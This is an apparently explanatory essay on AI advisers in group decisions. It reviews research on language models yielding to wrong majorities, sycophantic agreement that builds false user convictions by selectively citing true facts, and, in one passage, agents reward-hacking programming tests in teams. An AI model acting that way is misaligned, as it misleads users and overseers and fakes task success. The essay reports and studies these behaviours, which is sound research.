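An AI adviser is a poor tiebreaker if its recommendation depends on what the committee has already told it. For example, a member might mention in a question to the adviser that the other three favour approval. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026) tested the effect of this kind of information on six recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*.

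Researchers asked each model to fill the blank in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. They then gave it a choice of words that included its favourite and a less favoured one, first without any other answers and then after a list of other "participants" who had supposedly picked the less favoured word. When the model sometimes produced that word by itself, one participant raised the word's share of answers by 22 percentage points and ten raised it by 49. Five participants raised it almost as much as ten.

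Words the model had never produced also gained, but only if they fitted the meaning. A word close in meaning to the favourite gained 30 points with ten participants, while a word far from it gained nothing. An apparent majority therefore had the most influence where the model's own answers already varied. For the loan committee, the adviser is most likely to repeat the members' opinion on borderline applications, where they most need a separate one. The experiment used ten sentences, often with several acceptable words, so it measured movement towards a majority, not loss of accuracy.

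Hussain and Nielbo measured lost accuracy directly in 23 models whose developers had published their weights, the learned numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Each model answered a question alone and then again after reading the answers of other supposed models. The table shows how often it gave up a right answer for the wrong one that the others had given:

| Questions | One wrong peer | Wrong majority with one correct dissenter | Four wrong peers, unanimous |
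|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, multiple choice | 11% | 15% | 23% |
| Difficult science, multiple choice | 37% | 46% | 55% |
| Factual recall, no options given | 43% | 55% | 71% |

Some of these right answers were lucky guesses. When Hussain and Nielbo counted only answers that models had kept after one peer gave a wrong answer, four wrong peers still overturned 15% of them on general knowledge and 34% on difficult science. Larger models were no steadier than smaller ones, although more accurate models were steadier on the multiple-choice questions. Peers who claimed to be certain were less persuasive than peers who only stated an answer, while peers who added a one-line reason were slightly more persuasive.

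How often a model gives way also depends on who the majority appears to be. Soffer and colleagues gave 12 models wrong answers from seven supposed peers. The models adopted the wrong answer 13% of the time when the peers were unlabelled and 17% when they were labelled as AI systems like the models themselves. The rate for peers labelled as human was 12%, not significantly different from the rate for unlabelled peers. Team members who use several AI agents should therefore be wary of letting the agents read each other's recommendations.

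The two studies had different results on whether a correct ally reduces conformity. Hussain and Nielbo found that one correct dissenter did, as Asch had found in people. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct ally from the same group as the wrong majority made no significant difference, and that an ally from outside could make the model side with its own group more often. The studies used different prompts and counted peers differently, so it is hard to say which result would hold in practice. A team therefore can't assume that adding one dissenting agent will protect the others.

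### Separating uncertainty from sycophancy

A model that changes its answer when a user objects might be sycophantic, or it might already have been unsure. In *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) separated the two by asking seven models the same multiple-choice question many times and treating a model as certain if it always gave the same answer. They then had a supposed user suggest a new answer, which was always wrong, and recorded how often the model switched.

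On economics questions, the models switched 10% of the time when certain and 38% when uncertain. On medical diagnosis, the figures were 29% and 40%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the only model in the study without published weights, switched on 14% of business questions when certain and 30% when uncertain. Uncertainty therefore explains part of the switching, but models still switch a good deal when their answers never vary.

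Certainty in this sense means only that an adviser answers consistently, even if it is wrong. An adviser that always counted grants as sales would be perfectly certain about the bakery, but a member who objected would be right. Guo and colleagues tested a single objection. They did not test the agreement that can build up over a long conversation with one user.

Telling a model to resist peer pressure also makes it less likely to accept corrections. Hussain and Nielbo tested each method with peers who were unanimously wrong and with peers who were unanimously right. The strongest method from earlier research, which asked the model to reflect on its answer, preserved 7.9 percentage points more of its right answers on general knowledge, but the model also accepted 15.3 points fewer corrections. The people in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment faced the same trade-off, because what helped them keep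 their right answers also made them more likely to keep wrong ones.

Working through the problem before answering was the one exception. On general-knowledge questions whose answers the models could derive, it helped them keep 7.2 points more of their right answers and accept 9.6 points more corrections. It did not improve both on difficult science or factual recall, where the models' own working was unreliable. So a committee that doubts the figure for the bakery's income would do better to have the adviser recalculate it from the accounts than to ask the adviser whether it is sure.

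### Debate among AI agents

A team might hope that several copies of a model that yields too easily would correct each other by debating. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) gave difficult mathematics and science questions to groups of ten copies of one small model. In one condition, each copy read the other nine copies' answers and reasons before revising its own answer. In another, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others. Both conditions ended with a vote.

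With Qwen2.5-7B, one of three models that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested, debate on the science questions raised average agreement from 82% to 90% but lowered the accuracy of the vote from 67% to 61%. At least one copy had the right answer on 74% of the questions, so right answers were often outvoted. Debate never significantly beat separate revision with any of the three models, and it used two to three times as much text. Copies of another model, Ministral-3-8B, abandoned 70% of their right answers when they debated the mathematics questions, and they ended up agreeing less than copies that had worked alone.

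These were small models without assigned roles. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) had better results with larger models in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*. Three copies of Qwen3-32B reached 72% on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, compared with 66% for one copy, while two copies did no better than one. When two copies initially disagreed and one of them was right, they failed to settle on the right answer 63% of the time. With three copies this fell to 32%. Yao and colleagues compared the debates with a single model's answers, so some of the improvement may have come from having three votes rather than from the discussion.

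Agents in teams can also behave worse than lone agents without copying anyone. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that 7% of agents cheated on programming tasks when working alone, compared with 33% in a team's first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases.

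### Replaying human discussions with AI agents

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) offers the most direct comparison between human and AI groups. It used records of 100 online groups that had discussed a well-known logic puzzle. Participants see four cards and a rule, such as "if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other", and choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. For this rule, the right choice is the cards showing a vowel or an odd number, but most people choose incorrectly.

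Shao created one AI agent for each original participant and gave it that person's answer from before the discussion. The agents then held their own discussion. Of the human groups, 11% agreed unanimously on the right cards and 13% on wrong ones. Of the groups of agents in ordinary chat mode, 54% agreed on the right cards and 32% on wrong ones.

About a fifth of the human participants never posted a message. Shao scored them by their last recorded choice, so a silent member could prevent a group from counting as unanimous. Of the 45 human groups where everyone posted, 51% reached full agreement, compared with 85% of the chat groups that replayed them. That difference is still large, but the gap between 13% and 32% partly reflects how Shao scored silent members.

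A further test isolated the effect of the discussion. When the chat agents could not see each other's messages, 26% of groups agreed unanimously on the right answer and 4.7% on a wrong one. When they could, 55% agreed on the right answer and 32% on a wrong one. Discussion raised the share of groups reaching full agreement from 31% to 87%, but it also raised the share of unanimous verdicts that were wrong from 15% to 37%.

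The same model behaved differently when it reasoned at length before each reply. Its groups nearly always agreed, with or without messages, and 84% of them agreed on the right cards. Shao then replaced the letters and numbers with neutral words such as "maple" and "lantern" but kept the logic the same. Almost all the groups still agreed, but 74% of them agreed on a wrong answer. Shao did not repeat the hidden-message test on this version, so the wrong answers might have come from the discussion or from an error that all the agents shared from the start.

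Anyone who reviewed a mixed team's decisions from its final votes alone would face that ambiguity. The chat agents' separate answers made it possible to tell how much of their agreement the discussion had produced. Initial judgements would make this possible for a team of people.

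## How discussion leaves out facts and doubts that one member holds

A committee can reach false consensus even if nobody gives way. All four members favoured the haulage firm's loan before they met and still favoured it afterwards, so their initial judgements would show that they agreed before any of them had influenced the others. The committee went wrong because three members each knew a different reason to decline, and they never put those reasons together.

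### A hidden profile

In the table below, the AI adviser's summary gives everyone three reasons to approve the loan and one to decline it. Every reason has equal weight to keep the arithmetic simple.

| Who | Reasons to approve | Reasons to decline | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Rising sales, modern lorries, past loans repaid | Little cash, main customer leaving | 3 to 2 for approval |
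| Second member | The same three | Little cash, rent doubling | 3 to 2 for approval |
| Third member | The same three | Little cash, owner's other debts | 3 to 2 for approval |
| Fourth member | The same three | Little cash | 3 to 1 for approval |
| Whole committee | The same three | Little cash, main customer leaving, rent doubling, owner's other debts | 4 to 3 for declining |

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) gave human groups a problem with this structure. Participants in a simulated political caucus read partial descriptions of the candidates that were biased against the best one, then discussed whom to choose. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that groups chose the best candidate 83% of the time when every member had all the information. Groups with a hidden profile often failed to pool what they knew. Stasser and Titus proposed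 that this happens because members dwell on facts that everyone already has and bring up facts that support the option they already prefer.

Later experiments found the same weakness. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. Across 24 studies, human groups were much more likely to choose the best option when every member started with all the facts.

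Facts that everyone knows are more likely to come up simply because more people can mention them. Suppose each member has a 40% chance of mentioning any given fact they know, whichever side it supports. A fact that all four know goes unmentioned only if all four leave it out, so it comes up in 87% of meetings (1 − 0.6⁴). A fact that only one member knows comes up in 40%. The fourth member sees a case for declining only if all three private reasons come up, which happens in only 6% of meetings (0.4³). In 65% of meetings, no member sees a case for declining.

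The 40% is realistic. Zercher, Jussupow and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Teams Benefit From AI Team Members?*, found that teams of three students mentioned 39% of the facts that only one member knew and 58% of the facts they all knew. Once someone has mentioned a fact, teams also tend to repeat it more often if they all knew it already than if only one member did.

Encouraging people to share slightly more makes little difference. If the chance of mentioning a fact rose from 40% to 50%, all three private reasons would still come up in only one meeting in eight. Even at 80%, they would all come up only about half the time.

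Members' preferences make these omissions more likely. The second member favours approval on balance, so may think the rent is too minor to mention. If members were half as likely to mention facts that counted against their preferred option, all three reasons would come up in fewer than 1% of meetings.

Even when a member mentions a fact, the group may give it too little weight. Zercher and colleagues describe a tendency to trust information more when other members can confirm it. Nobody else on the committee has heard about the rent, so the second member's report may sound like a rumour. Groups also tend to compare preferences before facts. If the committee starts by asking who is in favour, every member will say yes.

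### Why the agreement is sincere

Discussion can leave out facts and doubts that one member holds even when no one is secretive or careless. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members of human groups had the same goals and earned money for good decisions. The groups still chose the inferior option most of the time.

The problem is hard to detect because the agreement is sincere. Nobody on the committee privately thinks the haulage loan is a mistake, so even a secret ballot would be unanimous. To find the problem, the team would need to record each member's reasons as well as their answers, and compare them with what came up in the meeting.

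Thinking of those reasons in advance may itself help. PsyBlog's *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, drawing on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues, reports that people are more likely to mention facts only they know if someone asks them to recall relevant information before the meeting.

Counting all the facts a group mentions would be a poor way to judge its discussion. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, asked groups of three to work out which of two professors had been nominated for a teaching award. The groups talked more about facts that all members knew, but only the amount they discussed of what a single member knew affected the quality of their decisions.

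Most of these experiments used strangers, who may be worse than colleagues at sharing what only one of them knows. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Strangers did best when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best when some clues were private. An established loan committee might therefore do better than the laboratory results suggest.

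### Whether an AI facilitator helps

An AI system might draw out missing facts without having access to them. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, tested this on 138 online groups of three, who had to choose the best of three candidates for a university post. Each candidate had ratings on ten attributes, and the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Candidate A had four, and B and C had three each. Everyone saw four of the attributes, and each member also saw two that the others did not. Before the discussion, one member's information favoured A, another's favoured B and the third's favoured C.

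In two thirds of the groups, GPT-5 acted as a facilitator. When someone posted a message, the model scored how useful it would be to summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging consensus. It intervened if the highest score was above 70 out of 100. It wrote to everyone in half of these groups and to each member privately in the other half.

The facilitator's instructions listed the attributes on which members held private information, though it did not know the candidates' ratings or which candidate was best. The loan committee's AI adviser would have no such list, so it would have no reason to ask the second member about the rent.

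Facilitation raised the share of groups that agreed unanimously on the best candidate from 32.6% to 56.5%, whether the messages were public or private. Córdova and colleagues reported the effect on unanimity as odds ratios of 4.11 for private messages and 4.75 for public ones. Those ratios correspond to 23 unanimous groups without facilitation, 37 with private messages and 38 with public ones, which gives these results for the 46 groups in each condition:

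| Facilitation | Unanimous for the best candidate | Unanimous for a worse candidate | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Private messages | 26 | 11 | 9 |
| Messages to the whole group | 26 | 12 | 8 |

Wrong unanimous votes rose from 17% of groups to 25%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every condition, roughly two thirds of unanimous groups were right, so unanimity was about as reliable as before. About three quarters of the additional unanimous votes were for the best candidate, compared with the one third expected from picking at random, so the facilitator did more than push groups into arbitrary agreement.

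But facilitation also made failures harder to spot. Without facilitation, 74% of the groups that failed to agree on the best candidate were visibly divided, compared with 43% with facilitation. Someone who reviewed only the divided votes would have missed more than half of the facilitated groups' failures.

It is less clear why the groups improved. Members of groups with a public facilitator mentioned 2.3 private facts about candidate A on average, compared with 1.9 in groups with private messages and 1.7 in groups without facilitation. Yet all three members had learned enough to see that A was best in about a third of groups, with or without facilitation. Most of the improvement came in the other groups, where unanimous votes for A rose from 19% to 48%. One member of each group had favoured A from the start and may have persuaded the others. Participants also earned a bonus only if all three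 voted for the best candidate, which gave a lone dissenter a reason to join the majority.

### A harder version of the task

Alsobay and colleagues had less success with a task in which every member started with the same wrong preference. In their experiment, 281 online groups of five chose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. When all the facts counted equally, the best city scored 6 and the runner-up 2, but each member's own facts favoured the runner-up. Some groups had no help, some saw a single message encouraging them to share information, and some had a facilitator, either a sixth participant or GPT-4o.

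GPT-4o got people to share more. Groups with GPT-4o mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups without help, and the share of groups in which every member contributed a new fact rose from 39% to 61%. But only 23% of the groups with GPT-4o chose the best city, compared with 31% of those without help, though this difference was not statistically significant. The human facilitators and the single message did not improve decisions either.

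Many of these groups had enough information but did not use it. The facts that came up favoured the best city in 63% of groups with GPT-4o and 60% of groups without help. The final choice was more closely linked to facts about the runner-up, which everyone had initially preferred, than to facts about the best city.

All five members reported the same decision in 254 of the 281 groups. Only about 74 groups chose the best city, so in at least 180 groups all five members reported choosing the same worse one. The survey asked what the group had decided rather than what each person believed, so some members may have had private doubts that it didn't record. But participants generally thought they had done well.

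The two experiments used different AI models, group sizes, payments and styles of facilitation, so they cannot show which difference mattered. Córdova and colleagues point out that the members of their groups did not all lean towards the same wrong candidate, which probably made the task easier. The loan committee has a harder task, because one AI-written summary has given all four members the same first impression.

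Members' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a facilitator is helping. *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025) tested a virtual co-host that pointed out problems during online meetings. People mostly ignored its suggestions, yet they rated meetings higher when it was present. One host thought a meeting was going well although one participant had spoken for only ten seconds in more than eight minutes. The participant agreed, which could mean the silence did no harm or nobody had realised what was missing.

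### When the AI system has facts of its own

A team might prefer an AI system that contributes facts over one that only asks for them. Zercher and colleagues tested the first kind with 81 student teams, who met face to face to choose an airline pilot. Some teams could consult "Alex", a chatbot based on ChatGPT. In one condition, Alex had all the facts that the three human members held between them. In another, Alex replaced the third member and had only that person's facts.

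Teams chose the right candidate 68% of the time when the chatbot, Alex, had all the facts. They were right 29% of the time when Alex had only a share of them and 28% of the time without Alex, which is about what guessing would achieve. Giving Alex all the facts helped largely because one participant could then see the whole profile, so the team no longer relied on members to pool what they knew.

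Teams whose chatbot, Alex, was partly informed mentioned 58% of the unshared facts, compared with 39% in teams without a chatbot, and they discussed Alex's private facts at length. They trusted Alex less than the other teams did and followed its recommendation only 41% of the time. They were often right to reject the recommendation, because Alex's facts pointed to a worse candidate, but they failed to combine those facts with their own. All eight teams that chose correctly in this condition included someone who had preferred the right candidate from the start.

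The loan committee's adviser resembles the partly informed Alex. It has the application but no information about the customer, the rent or the other debts. Its recommendation to approve would confirm what every member already thinks, and they could not tell from the summary that facts were missing.

An AI system can also change which facts people discuss without recommending anything. *Collective Attention in Human-AI Teams* (Zvelebilova, Savage and Riedl, 2024) studied 20 teams of three or four people who solved a puzzle with an AI voice assistant. People were 1.5 times as likely to discuss an object if the assistant had mentioned it. They also adopted its words for minor objects, even when they knew its help was poor and did not trust it. The study did not measure whether teams reached better decisions, but it suggests that an assistant that keeps mentioning the haulage firm's sales figures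 could draw discussion away from the rent, even in a sceptical committee.

### Devil's advocates and sincere dissenters

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against the option the group prefers. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports that human groups with a hidden profile made better decisions when they had a devil's advocate than when they discussed freely, but they also had more personal conflict. It warns that the improvement may be smaller when the profile is harder to uncover. *Information sampling and group decision making*, by Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues, reports a similar experiment in which a formal advocacy procedure led groups to discuss more information, both shared and unshared.

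The weakness of assigned dissent is that everyone knows the advocate may not mean it. Lee and colleagues (2025) cite 1980s studies by Schweiger and colleagues as evidence that a devil's advocate stimulates discussion. They cite later work by Nemeth, Schulz-Hardt and others for the objections that such dissent lacks authenticity and can make the group less accepting of the advocate. A sincere dissenter is more persuasive and may have noticed something the others have not. This fits PsyBlog's summary, which lists disagreement among members as one condition under which groups share more of their private facts.

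The haulage committee has no sincere dissenter to encourage. An assigned advocate who had read only the summary could point to the firm's low cash reserves, but would not know about the rent. The advocate's best chance of learning about it would be to ask a question that prompted the second member to mention it, such as whether any of the firm's costs were about to change.

A language model can play devil's advocate without risking its standing with colleagues. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of this with 120 groups that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. A separate AI system gave each group a recommendation. GPT-3.5, a much older model than those now available, then argued against either that recommendation or the majority's view. In some groups it only asked opening questions, and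 in others it also replied to what people wrote.

Of the four versions, only the one that challenged the AI recommendation and replied to members significantly improved accuracy. That result was borderline (p = 0.047), and with four versions tested, there was nearly a one in five chance that at least one would appear to work even if none did. No version significantly reduced how often groups followed wrong recommendations.

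People in the most accurate condition rated their own performance lowest, and they rated their teammates' information as less useful than groups without a devil's advocate did. Good challenges may make people less sure of themselves. If so, a team that chose its tools by members' satisfaction would tend to discard the useful ones.

An AI system can also put forward the views of people who are not in the room. *The Empty Chair* (2025) describes a tool that created fictional people with different backgrounds and opinions for delegates to a student assembly. Delegates valued being shown perspectives they had overlooked, but some worried that the tool would give a false sense of representation. For the loan committee, a fictional haulier could explain that haulage firms often depend on one customer, but only the first member could add that this firm's customer is leaving.

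### When an AI system speaks for a junior member

Some doubts go unspoken because voicing them is risky. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested two ways a language model might help. They set up 24 groups like those in their earlier experiment, with three "seniors" who controlled one "junior" member's bonus, and gave instructions that led the two sides to prefer different options. Each group worked once without AI help and once with the model. In some groups, the model posted its own counterarguments to the majority's view. In others, the junior could also send the model a private objection, which the model rephrased and posted as its own.

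The table gives the juniors' average ratings on a seven-point scale:

| Juniors' rating | No AI help | AI counterarguments | AI also relayed the junior's objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt safe to disagree | 4.25 | 4.08 | 3.17 |
| Felt marginalised | 3.46 | 2.92 | 4.42 |
| Satisfied with the process | 3.79 | 4.92 | 2.92 |

When the model offered counterarguments, juniors felt more satisfied and less marginalised, but no safer disagreeing, so the improvement in safety reported by the earlier, smaller experiment was not replicated. Having the model relay juniors' own objections made all three ratings worse. Juniors had expected the model to get their objections heard, but then saw the seniors dismiss what it posted. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

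*Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), a follow-up to the experiment, describes this as a form of invisibility. The system hid who had objected, and the majority gave the objection less weight because it seemed to come from a machine. Anyone who read the chat afterwards would also be unable to tell that a member of the group really disagreed, because the model posted objections of its own.

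The groups' final decisions matched the seniors' preference about 80% of the time. The tasks had no single right answer, so the experiment cannot show whether either kind of help improved decisions. It suggests that an AI objector is a poor substitute for a colleague's objection, although a lone dissenting AI adviser helped people keep their right answers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

### What AI-written summaries leave out

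An AI-written summary of a meeting can be accurate and still preserve a false consensus. If the rent was the only private fact anyone mentioned in the haulage discussion, accurate minutes would list three reasons to approve the loan and two to decline it. A member who missed the meeting and read the minutes would also approve the loan.

A summary might also drop a doubt that someone did voice. Direct evidence about the minutes of small meetings is lacking. The closest research concerns language models that summarize written opinions from many people in large consultations. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that summaries by several models represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. It identified minority opinions by asking people whether they thought their view was a minority one and, separately, by using software to find unusual comments.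 The two methods picked out largely different comments, but the summaries represented both sets less well.

A check that only looks for unusual wording would therefore miss many people who feel outnumbered. A member who quietly doubts a loan might use much the same words as everyone else. The software also picked out a comment about using AI to help ferment kombucha, though its writer did not claim to hold a minority view.

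*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites work by Zhu and colleagues showing that the order in which a model receives opinions also affects its summary of them. If that holds for meetings, the timing of a doubt might affect its chance of reaching the minutes. The problem may be milder in a small committee, because covering four people's views should be easier for a model than covering thousands.

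Groups made up only of AI agents can lose minority views too. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) examined whether such groups suppressed a correct minority view when the consensus was wrong. The audit left out one system that decided by counting votes, because it wrote no explanation that could be checked for the missing view. Minutes that recorded only a four-nil vote for the haulage loan would be impossible to check for the same reason. If they also listed each member's reasons, the second member could at least notice that the rent was missing.

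## How an agreeable AI turns a guess into a conviction

Recording each member's reasons helps only if those reasons depend on the facts of the loan. The restaurant's file held four reasons to approve, but the AI adviser wrote them for a member who had just said the application looked good. If that member had disliked the application, the adviser might have written four reasons to decline.

A longer conversation could make this worse. The member states a mild preference, and the adviser picks a supporting point from the file or invents one. Slightly more confident, the member repeats the view more firmly, and the adviser supports it again. Each reply looks like new evidence, although the member's opinion shaped what the adviser said.

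An adviser can agree without being sycophantic. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) gives the example of a user who says that 18 − 12 is 5. A model that agrees shows sycophantic agreement, but it would be right to agree if the user had said 6. Praise is a separate behaviour that can accompany either kind of agreement. On a single loan file, the committee can't tell which kind it received until it knows the outcome.

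### A model of the loop

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled this loop in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) to explain reports of people who became convinced of outlandish things during long chatbot conversations. One, an accountant named Eugene Torres, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. The researchers asked whether the same could happen to a user who reasoned perfectly.

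The user in the model has to decide between two answers, such as whether or not the restaurant will repay. Suppose that it will not, and that the user starts out thinking both answers equally likely. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. The user states a view, at random but in proportion to belief. A user who is 70% confident that the restaurant will repay says so 70% of the time.
2. The AI privately looks up two facts. Each fact favours the right answer with probability 3/5 and the wrong answer with probability 2/5.
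3. The AI reports one fact. With probability π, it replies sycophantically and gives whatever report would most strengthen the view that the user just stated, true or not. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates, on the assumption that the AI always reports a random fact truthfully.

The sycophancy rate π is 0 for an impartial AI and 1 for one that always tries to please. The AI only supports the user's latest statement and does not try to convince the user of either answer.

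In the fourth step, the user multiplies the odds of an answer by how much likelier the reported fact is if that answer is right. Here that is 3/5 divided by 2/5, or 1.5. A contrary fact divides the odds by 1.5, so what counts is the number of confirmations minus the number of contradictions:

After 11 net confirmations: 1.5¹¹ = 86.5, so the odds are 86.5 to 1, or 98.9%

After 12 net confirmations: 1.5¹² = 129.7, so the odds are 129.7 to 1, or 99.2%

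Twelve weak pieces of support are therefore enough to take an undecided user past 99%.

Only 40% of an impartial AI's reports would favour the wrong answer, and the chance that they would ever get 12 ahead is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%. With a sycophantic AI, a user who states the wrong view hears support for it with probability π + 0.4(1 − π), which is 70% when π is 0.5. Once π exceeds one sixth, a user who keeps stating the wrong view will hear more support for it than against it. A separate mathematical model in *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) also has a critical threshold, beyond which sycophantic feedback amplifies whatever the user believed at the start.

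Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven values of π and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the wrong answer. This was very rare with an impartial AI, but significantly more common even at a π of 0.1. At a π of 1, when no reply depended on the facts, half the users became 99% sure of the wrong answer. The other half became just as sure of the right answer, with no better grounds for believing it.

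False statements caused only part of the damage. The researchers also simulated an AI that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's view. It misled some users too, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic AI did at the same rate.

How often real models behave this way depends on which behaviour is counted. Chandra and colleagues put π at roughly 50% to 70%, based on a 2025 study by Fanous and colleagues. That study found sycophantic behaviour in 58% of cases, but models switched from a right answer to a wrong one in only 15%.

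### Two partial remedies

An AI that states only true facts can still choose which ones to state. In the model, a sycophantic but truthful AI has two facts to choose from and can support the wrong view if at least one favours it. This happens 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²), compared with 40% for a fact picked at random. With ten facts, the AI could find support 99% of the time. A loan file contains far more than ten facts, so a true and relevant point in favour of approval is nearly always available.

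In the simulations, restricting the AI to true statements made false convictions rarer, but they still became more common as π rose, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1.

The other remedy was to warn the user that the AI may be sycophantic. A warned user estimates how sycophantic the AI is as the conversation goes on and discounts its replies accordingly. This worked better against an extremely sycophantic AI than against a moderate one. False convictions were significantly more common than with an impartial AI at values of π from 0.1 to 0.5, but became less common from 0.6 upwards, because the sycophancy was then easy to spot. A moderately sycophantic AI is harder to handle because many of its replies are informative.

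Combining the two remedies did not solve the problem either. False convictions were rarer than among unwarned users, but still more common than with an impartial AI once π reached 0.2. The truthful AI misled warned users more than the AI that could invent facts did. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selection is harder to detect than invention.

Real people may benefit less from a warning than an ideal reasoner would. Chandra and colleagues note that Torres came to suspect his chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), several users who noticed the behaviour saw it as friendliness, and some valued it as emotional support.

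### Why confirmation can add confidence but no knowledge

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) describe sycophancy as a sampling problem. A sycophantic adviser draws its examples from the world as the user has described it, rather than from the world itself as an impartial adviser would, and the user mistakes those examples for independent evidence.

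Suppose that 100 people each think it 60% likely that the restaurant will repay. Sixty of them tell the adviser that it will, and 40 that it won't. The adviser gives each person a fact that fits the stated view with probability 3/5. About 52 people then receive a fact in favour of repayment (60 × 0.6 + 40 × 0.4), which raises their confidence to 69%. The other 48 receive a contrary fact, which lowers theirs to 50%. The average is

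0.52 × 69.2% + 0.48 × 50% = 60%

The group's average belief is the same as when they started. Batista and Griffiths prove that this holds for any set of hypotheses and any kind of data, provided that people state views in proportion to their beliefs. It also holds whether or not the restaurant can repay, because the calculation doesn't use the restaurant's actual finances.

Individuals do change, however. If the conversations went on long enough, about 60 of the 100 would become nearly certain that the restaurant will repay, and about 40 that it won't. Each could point to a long record of evidence.

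Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to work out the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers were even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot based on GPT-5.1 their best guess and how confident they were. Between rounds, they received another sequence that fitted the actual rule. Someone who guessed "increases by two" might get 8, 10, 12, which fits the guess, or 2, 8, 14, which rules it out.

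The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences. The table shows how many people found the rule and how their confidence changed between the first round and the third, on a 100-point scale:

| How the chatbot chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
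| No instructions (default chatbot) | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The default chatbot did about as badly as one told to confirm people's guesses. Its examples could fit both the real rule and the participant's narrower one, so it did not need to say anything false. Random sequences helped because they often broke the narrower rule.

Some of the comparisons are weaker than the table suggests. The difference in success between confirming and contradicting sequences could be due to chance. Nobody did the puzzle without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether the default chatbot was worse than no help. People who saw random sequences were also more likely to drop out, and about 16% of them never gave a final confidence rating. Even if that many more of them had failed, their success rate would still be about 25%, four times the rate with the default chatbot.

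The experiment lasted only three rounds, so participants saw just two sequences beyond the original 2, 4, 6. This gave the default chatbot little opportunity to build up their confidence, but it also gave them little opportunity to become suspicious. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can choose uninformative examples without being instructed to, but weaker evidence of how sure someone would be after an hour.

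### When users have other sources

A loan officer can phone the landlord or look at the accounts, but the user in Chandra and colleagues' model hears only from the AI. We can use their figures to estimate how much outside checking would make up for this. Suppose the user is nearly sure of the wrong answer and almost always states it, and the AI has a π of 0.5 and can invent facts. Out of ten replies, seven would support the wrong answer and three would oppose it, a net gain of four for the wrong answer. Ten facts from an impartial outside source would include about four for the wrong answer and six against, a net loss of two. The user would therefore need more than two outside facts for every AI reply to start doubting the wrong answer.

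If the AI could state only true facts, one outside fact for every five replies would be enough to keep the user's beliefs from drifting. Truthfulness alone is a partial remedy, but it makes outside checks much more effective.

### Agreeable advice that improves decisions

An agreeable adviser may also know things that the user doesn't. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) tested the balance between help and flattery on 1,510 people in the United States. Each person completed ten of 30 decision tasks, which ranged from estimating a tax bill to sharing money with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. On some tasks they then talked for up to four minutes with a chatbot based on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and on others they decided without it.

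The chatbot was sycophantic, since 62% of the arguments it raised favoured the participant's leaning. Yet the conversations closed about a fifth of the gap between the final choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. They also made people slightly more accurate on tasks with a right answer and more confident in general. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82% predicted that the chatbot would drive people further apart.

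A second version of the chatbot, instructed to make people feel confident in their leaning, raised the share of supportive arguments to 77%. The two sides then came no closer together, but they did not move significantly further apart. So sycophancy did push people towards their starting views, as both mathematical models predict, but the useful information in the replies had an opposite effect that was at least as strong. Participants may also have discounted the usual amount of flattery. Those who used AI tools every week came closer together than those who used them less.

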